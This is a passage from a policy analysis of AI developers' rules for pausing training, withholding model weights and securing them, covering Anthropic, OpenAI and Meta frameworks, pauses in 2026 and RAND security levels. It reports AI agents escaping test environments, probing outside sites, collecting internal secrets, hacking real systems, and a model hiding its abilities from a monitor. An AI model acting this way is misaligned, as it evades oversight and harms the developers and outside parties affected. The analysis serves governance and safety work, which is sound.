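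The restriction covers the smallpox virus more tightly than knowledge about it. Scientists published the virus's complete genetic sequence in the 1990s. In 2017 news broke that a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The two laboratories' monopoly on smallpox now depends partly on nobody rebuilding it the same way. WHO rules forbid other laboratories from making the complete virus, and the new US policy bans federal funding for recreating any eradicated pathogen.

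The system has had failures. Epstein recounts that in 2014 vials of smallpox virus turned up in a US government laboratory that should have got rid of them 35 years earlier. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after defecting that the Soviet Union had secretly produced large quantities of the virus. If so, one of the two countries trusted to keep the virus was among the worst offenders. The WHO can inspect the official stocks, but it can't show that no others exist.

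### GPT-2: a delay that outsiders ended early

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. At first it published only a version less than a tenth of that size, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it gave several universities early access so they could study possible misuse.

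In August, two recent graduates published their own model of the same size. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, using OpenAI's published description. OpenAI still waited until November to release its own, but anyone could download a model of that kind from August.

OpenAI said when it released the full GPT-2 model that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had built a detector that recognised about 95% of GPT-2's text, but did not consider that good enough to use alone. This case is weak evidence that staged release prevents harm, because GPT-2's text may have been too poor to be worth misusing, but it shows that a delay achieves little if a competitor can cheaply train an equal model. OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a hosted service in 2020 and never published its weights. It next published a language model's weights in 2025, with gpt-oss.

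### Why some restrictions lasted

Restrictions on information usually came after too many people already knew it or could work it out. Fouchier had spoken at a conference, Merkle's paper had gone to reviewers, and Morland had started from public sources. Restrictions on plutonium and smallpox virus lasted longer because few people had these materials and they were hard to make. The timing of a control therefore matters less if what it covers is hard to recreate and its holders can keep it to themselves.

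Model weights are hard to make but as easy to copy as a paper. Smallpox virus also multiplies, but growing it requires a laboratory and endangers a thief. A company can therefore keep weights private for years, as OpenAI has with GPT-3, but after a public leak, restriction fails even faster than secrecy about the hydrogen bomb did.

The lesson that controls on publication come too late needs adjusting for AI models. Virologists do their work in order to publish it, and stopping them means overriding their career interests, their journals and sometimes the law on free speech. A company usually loses nothing by keeping its weights secret, and may earn more. Release can therefore still be restricted after a model is finished, provided the company has good security before the model becomes dangerous.

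### Weights do the work that a paper only describes

After the bird flu dispute, the NSABB suggested four signs that communication of research might need to be restricted: the research could cause substantial harm, the harm could come soon, defences are inadequate, and misuse would take little extra information and only readily available skills and materials. A paper on an airborne virus often doesn't show the last sign, because its readers still need a good laboratory and experience with viruses.

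An open-weight model that can find and exploit software flaws would meet that test much more easily, because a criminal who doesn't understand the attacks can still run the model and choose its targets. The difference is smaller for biology, because users of even an excellent model would still have to grow the virus themselves. But the model can answer questions and correct mistakes along the way, which a paper cannot. The case for restricting such models is therefore stronger than the case was for redacting the bird flu papers.

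Some arguments for open publication are also weaker for weights. Other programmers could learn Bernstein's method by reading his source code, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. In February 2026 a US appeals court ruled against a company that publishes files for 3D-printed guns and set out a test for how far the law protects code as speech. Judges could similarly distinguish weights from code that people write for each other to read. Researchers do need weights for experiments, but a developer can sometimes give them access without publishing the weights, much as the WHO lets scientists study smallpox in two laboratories.

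### Deciding before the results exist

Pathogen policy shifted from controlling papers to controlling experiments because it is easier to avoid creating a danger than to keep it secret. For AI, this would mean deciding before training whether a company could safely keep the model it expects to produce. Some virologists objected to the US rules because nobody can know in advance what an experiment will produce. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have begun. Reviewers therefore have to judge a proposed experiment by the results they can reasonably expect.

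Funders can also set conditions for stopping research partway. When the National Institutes of Health funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, it set a numerical development threshold, requiring the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. In 2021 the agency said the grant holder had failed to promptly report a result that should have triggered a stop, which the grant holder disputed. Such a threshold is easier to apply in AI, where a company can test a model repeatedly during training, but it still depends on someone reporting the result.

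### When the decision belongs to the company that profits

In biology, cryptography and nuclear research, the people who did the work did not have the final say on who could have it. A virologist who wanted to publish could not approve the licence to do so, and under the 2017 rules a department-level panel, above the funding agency, reviewed risky projects, partly to avoid a conflict of interest. Those who decided were still not neutral, since the NSA had an interest in keeping other people's codes breakable and governments had their own reasons to keep nuclear secrets.

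The same company usually trains an AI model, assesses its danger and decides whether to release it. If it sells hosted access, it has a commercial reason to call open weights dangerous even when they are not. A company that gains from wide use of its models has a reason to understate the danger. It can be hard to tell caution from self-interest, as the case of GPT-2 shows. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and only the few outsiders with early access could test the full model to check.

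US pathogen policy offers only a partial remedy. It works mainly through research grants, so a privately funded laboratory can largely avoid it. This gap would be larger in AI, where companies pay for almost all training of the most capable models, so a similar policy would miss nearly all of the work it was meant to control. The 2026 policy also does not cover purely computational biology unless it involves a country or organisation on the government's list of concern. A company can therefore train a model to design dangerous viruses without breaking the policy, even though the government would not fund anyone to make those viruses.

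## What it means to stop development, and whether developers do it

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised that in the most extreme circumstances they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, according to the UK government's announcement. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) list Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), which both publish open-weight models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not signatories.

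The promise was voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It treated development and deployment alike, so the difference between the two thresholds comes from the companies' own frameworks. It did not define "not develop" for a model a company has already partly trained.

### What a company can stop

Suppose a company finds during training that its model can break into well-defended servers. The company can halt that training run, keep the last saved copy and resume from there later. It can also pause all training runs above a certain size. This delays its other large models too, but small experiments continue and may make the next large run more effective.

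If the model is already finished, the company can stop fine-tuning it and building new tools for it, but let staff keep using it as it is. The company can also end internal use or delete the weights.

These steps address different dangers. Halting a run keeps the model from becoming more capable, but someone can still steal the half-trained weights. Ending internal use prevents accidents and misuse by staff, but not theft. Deletion does prevent theft, and it is the only step the company can't undo without training the model again. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved instead of deleting it, so it could restore the model without retraining.

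Most frameworks refer only to "development", without saying which of these steps they mean.

| Rule | What must stop | Who may let the work continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Further development of a Critical model, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal panel; the board can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI's alert rule, August 2026 | The training run or evaluation that set off a serious alert, unless staff can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm | Not specified |
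| Meta's framework, 2025 | Development of a critical model; a few experts keep access | Not specified; Meta needed adequate safeguards first |
| Meta's framework, 2026 | Nothing automatically; development of a critical model may continue only under conditions | One of two named executives approves deployment, including internal use |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Development and deployment, in two situations that depend on competitors | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board's approval |

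OpenAI's alert rule is the most precise, because it specifies both the activity and the deadline. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity themselves. Its rule for Critical models is much vaguer and leaves unclear whether engineers may keep using the version they already have, which could be the more dangerous activity if that version runs as an agent inside the company.

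### How firm stopping rules have fared

Firm rules for stopping development were normal around the time of the Seoul summit. METR compared three companies' policies and found that they set conditions for halting both development and deployment. The best known was Anthropic's. PC Gamer quotes its first version, from September 2023, as stating that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

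Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that the total risk depends on several developers. In its view, if one paused while the others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it.

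Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay development in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic must delay in two situations. In the first, it has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

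One careless competitor close behind is therefore enough to free Anthropic from both duties. Anthropic's own safeguards are also under the most pressure in that situation. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

Anthropic can still pause development voluntarily, as any company can without a policy. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause "in any circumstances in which" it deemed a pause appropriate, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic (2026)).

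Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it had already revised the policy three times, and it added new duties when it removed the old one. It must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and explain why it believes the benefits justify them. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. Outsiders will learn more about Anthropic's reasons than before, but the policy no longer sets a level of danger at which the company has to stop.

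Six weeks after Anthropic's change, Meta removed "Stop" from its critical tier. OpenAI's rule for Critical models is now the firmest of the three companies' rules, but OpenAI is rewriting it.

### The pauses of 2026

Although the written rules became weaker, companies did stop some of their work in 2026.

| When | What stopped | Stated cause | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI soon restored a limited form of code execution and cleared other work case by case |
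| Announced August 18 | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | The break-in, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent had reached the internet from its test environment | 11 days |
| November to January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | A decision to improve security and alignment first; no incident | At least six weeks |

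Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes later.

OpenAI announced the September pause on the 25th. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes of the agent's escape and the review team received it three minutes later. OpenAI permanently abandoned the affected run and decided to begin a new one with more measures against such behaviour. It paused its other runs for 11 days, and ChatGPT and the API stayed available throughout.

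OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Nobody outside the company could have checked whether it had met the condition for resuming, because that depended on OpenAI's own confidence rather than a test result.

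During the same pause, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The decision concerned release and would not by itself have stopped anyone from training or using the model inside the company.

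Anthropic had also slowed down before its November delay. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models got out of test environments. According to 北京商报, it then paused non-essential training, froze the configuration of some of its reinforcement learning environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams.

### How much a six-week delay achieves

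Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That is at most about 7% of the six weeks.

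Both could be right. Six weeks is a long time for a company to delay its next model, but Anthropic's research continued, so its staff could use those weeks to find better training methods and get more out of the models they already had. When pretraining begins in January, it may start from a better design, which could make up much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimated delay is slightly too short. The estimate comes from a group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, although a small effect doesn't obviously help its case.

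Anthropic will also try a partial stop to internal use, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress the group expects would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by four. The wait is shorter than the pretraining delay, but it applies to each new model and slows the use of AI to build better AI. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that which activity a company stops can matter more than how long it stops.

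### Whether a published threshold caused any of these pauses

OpenAI's August pause comes closest. One of its two causes was evidence that Astra might have reached Critical, the level at which the company's framework requires a halt. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a model that OpenAI had rated only High. The pause also extended beyond Astra to the latest models intended for deployment. The threshold probably contributed, but it's hard to know whether OpenAI would have paused without the break-in.

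The threshold's effect is clearer in the work that stayed paused afterwards, because that work was on hold until it met the stricter controls OpenAI had introduced for a model that might be Critical.

OpenAI paused in September because its containment had failed, apparently not because of a capability threshold. Its alert rule might have required it to halt the run in question, but not all training of its most capable models. Anthropic decided that it wanted a higher standard than it had, and delayed to give itself time to reach it. The delay did not result from either of the situations in its policy.

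This is encouraging evidence that companies can stop expensive work even while competitors continue, though it also suggests that published thresholds may not predict when a company will stop.

No developer that mainly publishes open weights appears to have stopped development because a model reached such a threshold. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, but that was a delay in release. Meta does not appear to have announced a pause either, although its models also hacked real systems during tests. This may not reflect recklessness, since most open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones and their developers have had less reason to stop. DeepSeek has also published no threshold for stopping development.

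### Why a company may not keep its own stopping rule

A company can stop development for about as long as its lead lasts before a competitor catches up. If it is three months ahead and needs six weeks to improve its security, it will still be ahead when it resumes. If it needs a year of research to make a model safe, a competitor will reach the same level nine months before the research is finished, so stopping delays the danger by at most three months. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead over China.

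A company that stops development alone can still reduce the risk of an accident. Suppose four companies each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophic accident, independently of one another. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If one company stops for good, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. A competitor's model can replace one that criminals would have misused, but the competitor does not take on the stopped company's risk of an accident.

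Anthropic's argument works only if the other companies also become more dangerous when a careful one drops out. If their individual risk rises from 5% to 7%, the total becomes 1 − 0.93³, or 19.6%, and stopping has made things worse. The break-even point in this example is about 6.6%. Nobody has measured this effect. It is plausible when a company leaves the race and can no longer influence its competitors, but much less so when one pauses for six weeks. The argument is therefore a stronger case against an open-ended stop than against any duty to pause.

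A stopping rule is also weaker when the company that would lose by stopping decides whether the rule applies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and OpenAI also leaves such decisions to its executives. They know more about their models than anyone else does, but stopping in a doubtful case could mean losing months of work.

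Finally, a company can move the threshold as its models approach it. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult." Two weeks later it replaced its whole policy, and the corresponding threshold now concerns its entire research staff rather than only entry-level researchers. In July it narrowed the other way a model can reach that threshold, so that a model no longer qualifies if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress constant.

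Anthropic had reasons for these changes. The July revision makes sense if the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. Crossing the February threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case about misalignment, not necessarily to pause, and it was already publishing similar reports. Still, when a company changes a threshold that its models are about to cross, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting the threshold or avoiding its requirements.

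Amodei has made a promise that is even harder to test. He considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He does not say what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

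### Audits, joint commitments and conditions

Outside reviewers can make self-assessment more trustworthy. Under Anthropic's policy, they must have no financial interest in the company, see a nearly complete version of its risk report and publish their criticism. But this review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for it. About once a year, a separate review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. None of these reviewers can order a stop. Publicity may still have some effect, because a company that ignores a damning review will have to explain itself to its staff and customers.

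Joint commitments address competition more directly, because no leading company loses its place if all of them stop at the same level. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff in September, and adds that competitors may be hard to persuade. The Seoul companies had made a joint promise, but with separate thresholds, so each could comply by setting its own high enough.

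OpenAI proposed shared limits in November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each threshold before going further. As a common measure, OpenAI suggests perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or how to pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The check could be hard to pass, since OpenAI's monitor rarely caught Astra when the model hid its abilities on instruction.

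Companies could also replace bans with conditions they can meet. A company that would lose its lead by obeying a ban has a reason to rewrite it. OpenAI has proposed a requirement to write down the evidence for safety before continuing a training run. This is less of a burden than a ban, and it applies before anyone has agreed that a model is dangerous. The run waits by default until someone has made the case for continuing, but that works only if somebody is willing to reject a poor case. The AI Futures Project doubts that safety cases are the right way to slow development at present, and prefers limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

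A fixed waiting period avoids part of this problem. Amodei proposes that the law make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Someone would still have to decide which models are significantly more capable. After that, an auditor would mainly need to check when the company finished the model and when it first used the model for research. Nobody at the company would have to admit that its own model was too dangerous.

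## Securing and overseeing models that are kept inside

Withholding a model gives a developer two tasks that publishing it would not. The developer has to protect the weights for as long as they exist, and it has to decide which of its own people may use the model, for what purposes, and whether anyone outside should know.

### Five levels of protection against theft

The usual standard for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues wrote for the American research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways to attack a company that holds weights and defined five security levels (SL), each based on the kind of attacker it should probably stop.

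| Level | Attacker | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | The leading state hacking agencies, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
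| SL5 | The very best of those agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

To approach SL3, a company mainly has to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely guarded systems, give fewer people access to them, and have staff use the model through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. SL5 also requires completely isolated networks and hardware that protects the weights while the model runs. The RAND team thought that no company could reach SL5 yet, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

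Limiting outgoing traffic is one of the simpler measures. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief who can send a gigabit per second needs a little over two hours to copy it. If the company caps traffic from those machines at a megabit per second, the same theft takes about three months, long enough that someone will probably notice. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025, when it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to a model. These controls don't help if another copy is stored on a machine without the cap.

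No leading developer appears to have published an outside assessment of its security level, so the best guide is each company's stated aims. Anthropic meant its ASL-3 protections to stop criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. This is roughly SL3 without the protection against sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended SL2 for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that it had invested in insider-threat safeguards for its unreleased weights, but it didn't name a level.

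In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents, starting from inside the company, collected hundreds of its internal secrets. Nobody has reported that they took model weights. But a company at SL3 should withstand a hostile insider, so OpenAI was probably not reliably at that level. It has since rebuilt its research systems so that frontier training happens behind three barriers, with no internet connection. The barriers are meant to contain the models, but they should also make the weights harder to steal.

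How much a company gains from a higher security level depends on what thieves would do with the weights. In the worked example, the development limit was 6/(1,200*s*), where *s* is the chance of a leak. Suppose the yearly chance of a public leak is 10% at SL2 and 1% at SL3, and the yearly chance of theft by a state is 40% at SL2 and 20% at SL3. If a state that keeps the weights to itself does a tenth as much harm as a public leak, moving to SL3 raises the development limit from 3.6% to about 17%. If the state does as much harm as a public leak, the limit rises only from 1% to 2.4%. A company that mainly fears theft by a state therefore needs SL4 or better before it has much room to keep developing a dangerous model.

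### Developers organised for sharing

Even SL3 is a big change for a developer that normally publishes its models. If it releases every model within weeks of completion, a leak only makes a model public a few weeks early, so the company has little reason to pay for strong protection. Its researchers can copy half-trained versions between machines. It may give outside engineers the files early so that their software works on release day, or train on rented computers that another firm's staff maintain. When it builds a model that it can't publish, it has to find and secure every copy, and change habits that had worked well for years.

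A thief may also find such a model easier to use. If it has the same design as the developer's earlier open-weight models, free software that runs those models will run the stolen one. Someone who steals a closed model may also have to steal or reconstruct the code that runs it.

Meta's 2026 framework only partly addresses this problem. Security for a moderate-risk model depends on how Meta plans to deploy it, so a model that Meta expects to publish may get little protection. Meta monitors a model's abilities throughout development, but if the decisive tests come near the end of training, a model that turns out to be high-risk may have spent months under the looser rule. Tightening security at that point would not recover any copy stolen earlier.

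Meta learned early that it has little control over model weights once other people have them. On February 24, 2023, it announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept spreading, and by mid-March a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop. No disaster is known to have followed. In July, Meta let anyone download the successor, Llama 2, and use it for most commercial purposes.

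The number of recipients made a leak likely from the start. If 500 people have a copy and each has a 1% chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one of them will is 99%. Better screening that cut the individual risk to 0.1% would still leave a 39% chance of a leak.

### From a small number of experts to "protocols"

Even inside a company, the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can copy the weights. If each of them has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, a company with 3,000 such people has a 26% chance of a leak that year, compared with 0.5% for a company with 50.

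Meta's 2025 framework was strong in one respect, since it limited access to a core research team for high-risk models and to a small number of experts for critical-risk ones. The 2026 version sets no such limits. At both tiers, Meta promises to "initiate protocols for heightened access controls to model weights", and at the critical tier the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk must oversee those protocols. A good protocol could be safer than a limit on headcount, for instance if nobody could copy the weights without a second person's approval. But outsiders can't tell from this wording whether 20 people or 2,000 will have access to the weights.

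In both versions, Meta promises to protect a critical model against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It doesn't attach this qualifier to the high tier, so read literally, it promises more protection for the less dangerous model. Meta may have meant the reverse, that it will do everything possible to protect a critical model and apply an ordinary standard to a high-tier one.

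Either way, "commercially practicable" lets Meta leave a weakness in place if fixing it would burden the business too much. Suppose Meta needed SL4 to keep a state from stealing a critical model, and SL4 would slow its research by a third. Meta could call this impracticable, leave the weights at SL3 and still keep its promise on security. It would then have to justify further development under the separate condition that the remaining risk is acceptable. If Meta had instead promised to stop a particular kind of attacker, as in RAND's levels, failing to do so would break the promise regardless of the burden on its business.

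### Whether strict limits on access prevent development

Meta argues that the tightest limits on access to a critical model's weights are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because more of the team has to work with the model. This argument is only partly convincing, because most of the team can work with a model without being able to copy it. They can send test questions or training jobs to a locked system and get back answers and measurements.

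OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence against Meta's claim. The company kept working on the model under its stricter controls and released it less than four weeks after introducing them.

But Meta is right about some of the work. A program that trains a model has to read and change the weights, so whoever writes it could also make it copy them. Checking every job for this takes time. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need to see much more than its answers. OpenAI also had to pause work that did not meet its new rules. Strict limits probably make development slower and more expensive but not impossible, at least up to SL4. Meta's claim might well be true at SL5, but nobody has tried to develop a model at that level.

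The argument also creates a problem under Meta's own rules, which allow further development of a critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. If the model is critical because thieves could misuse its partly trained weights, training it to refuse harmful requests won't help, since the thieves could undo that training. The obvious safeguard is to strictly limit access, but Meta says this prevents development. Meta would then have to stop development after all, or show that looser limits are safe enough.

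### Who may use a withheld model

Most employees use a new model as an assistant in their ordinary tools and never need the weights. OpenAI has described how a model reaches that stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article on the company's November document, reports that staff at first use a model only in a contained research environment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before staff can use it in everyday work.

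OpenAI tests the new model for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how it tends to behave. OpenAI then adds the same filters the public version would have against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

OpenAI treats internal deployment as a major change in risk, because it gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Internal use is partly meant to show how the model behaves in real work before the company decides whether to release it. If OpenAI decided against release, the trial would have no natural end, and staff could keep using the model for years under an approval meant for a test period.

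The internal Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The review concerns whether a model is safe enough for everyday work. OpenAI does not appear to require separate approval for particular uses, so an engineer could use the same model to fix a web page or help design its successor.

Meta has promised to regularly assess whether internal use of its models could lead to a catastrophe and, "as appropriate", to send the relevant authorities a summary called an internal-use risk report. It has also promised to send quick updates if relevant abilities grow at an unprecedented rate. Meta's 2025 section on transparency included no similar commitment. Except where a statute requires a report, Meta decides when one is appropriate, and it has not promised to publish any. The public would see the evidence only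 if Meta later released the model, because its release reports must cover risks seen during internal use. Authorities could learn more from internal-use reports about cases like the one in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

Meta's employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. However, every report eventually goes to the internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The last two also approve deployments, so a complaint about a deployment decision would reach the people who made it.

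DeepSeek's ethics committee rules only on publishing weights. If it refuses to release a model, the published rules don't stop DeepSeek's staff from using it.

### Outsiders inside the company

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. They work on site in a secure environment, under rules on conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication.

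Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

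These restrictions do more damage when a model is withheld. Customers and independent researchers may find problems that assessors overlook in a released model, but only insiders can find them in a withheld one. An assessor may not know what to ask about, and a chance conversation might be the only way to learn that one team uses a model for something nobody mentioned in the official briefing.

OpenAI has a reason to be careful, since every assessor is one more insider who could leak something. But that is a better reason to withhold the model weights from assessors than to withhold staff Slack messages, which they could read without access to the weights.

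Work by outsiders can have an effect even if they have no power to stop anything. According to NPR, a recent report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation.

### The government's request to Meta

The US government also wants to see models before their release. In June 2026 it was pressing Meta by email to submit its models for voluntary review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report. Meta was the only major American developer without such an agreement. The company told Reuters it hoped to sign soon, but it is unclear whether it has. The reviewing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Kuo's *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (2026).

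*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the reviews voluntary "at least in name". Meta had reason to take the request seriously, because earlier that month the government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two models.

An executive order of June 2 invited developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The timing depends on a planned release, so a company that intends to keep a model for its own staff might never offer it. The government finalised the detailed framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it had not published the document. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework also covers models that companies keep for internal use.

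| Arrangement | Can it stop staff from using a model? | Who outside the company learns of the model? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's review before staff use | Yes, a model that fails stays in research | Nobody, as a rule | A system card if OpenAI releases the model; incidents that it decides to disclose |
| Meta's internal-use risk report | No | Authorities, "as appropriate" | Nothing, unless Meta releases the model |
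| DeepSeek's ethics committee | No, as far as the published rules show | Any outside experts the committee invites | A summary of the results and reasons, if DeepSeek publishes the weights |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | No | The assessors, within an agreed scope | What the assessors publish under OpenAI's rules |
| US government review | No, the review is voluntary | The government, if the developer submits the model | Apparently nothing; the framework itself was unpublished |

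In most of these arrangements, the public learns about a model when the company releases it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company to publishing its regular safety findings "with each frontier model release". The public may therefore learn least about models their developers considered too dangerous to release. OpenAI's rules on incidents are a partial exception. Any employee can propose disclosing an incident, and if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

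### What to do with the model

A company that withholds a model can recover some of its investment by letting staff use it. It can also use the model to train a smaller one that is safe to publish. In April 2025 Meta published Llama 4 Maverick, which it trained partly on the answers of Behemoth, a much larger model that was still unfinished and unreleased. A smaller model trained this way needs its own assessment, because it may pick up dangerous skills along with useful ones.

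Hosting a model without releasing its weights gives outsiders much of the benefit and brings in money to pay for security. OpenAI chose to host Astra. But hosting requires filters that work, and a small developer of open-weight models may have neither good filters nor enough computers to serve millions of people.

A developer can also limit access to people it has vetted. OpenAI does this through Daybreak, a programme for cyber defenders, and with Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage before strong attack tools become widely available. Meta says it will consider giving defenders access to a model with dangerous hacking skills. Its candidates include widely used open-source projects as well as large software companies, so volunteers who maintain important software might get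 access too.

Vetted partners should normally use the model on the developer's servers. If a developer with a 2% yearly risk of a leak gives copies to ten equally secure partners, the total yearly risk rises to about 20%, and in the worked example the development limit falls from 25% to 2.5%. A power company that can't send its data outside may still need its own copy, but each such copy adds risk.

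Delaying release has few drawbacks at first, but the risk of theft adds up. If that risk is 2% a year, the chance that someone takes the weights within five years is nearly 10%. The model also loses value as competitors catch up. After a few years, the developer may be paying to guard a model that is still dangerous but no longer very useful.

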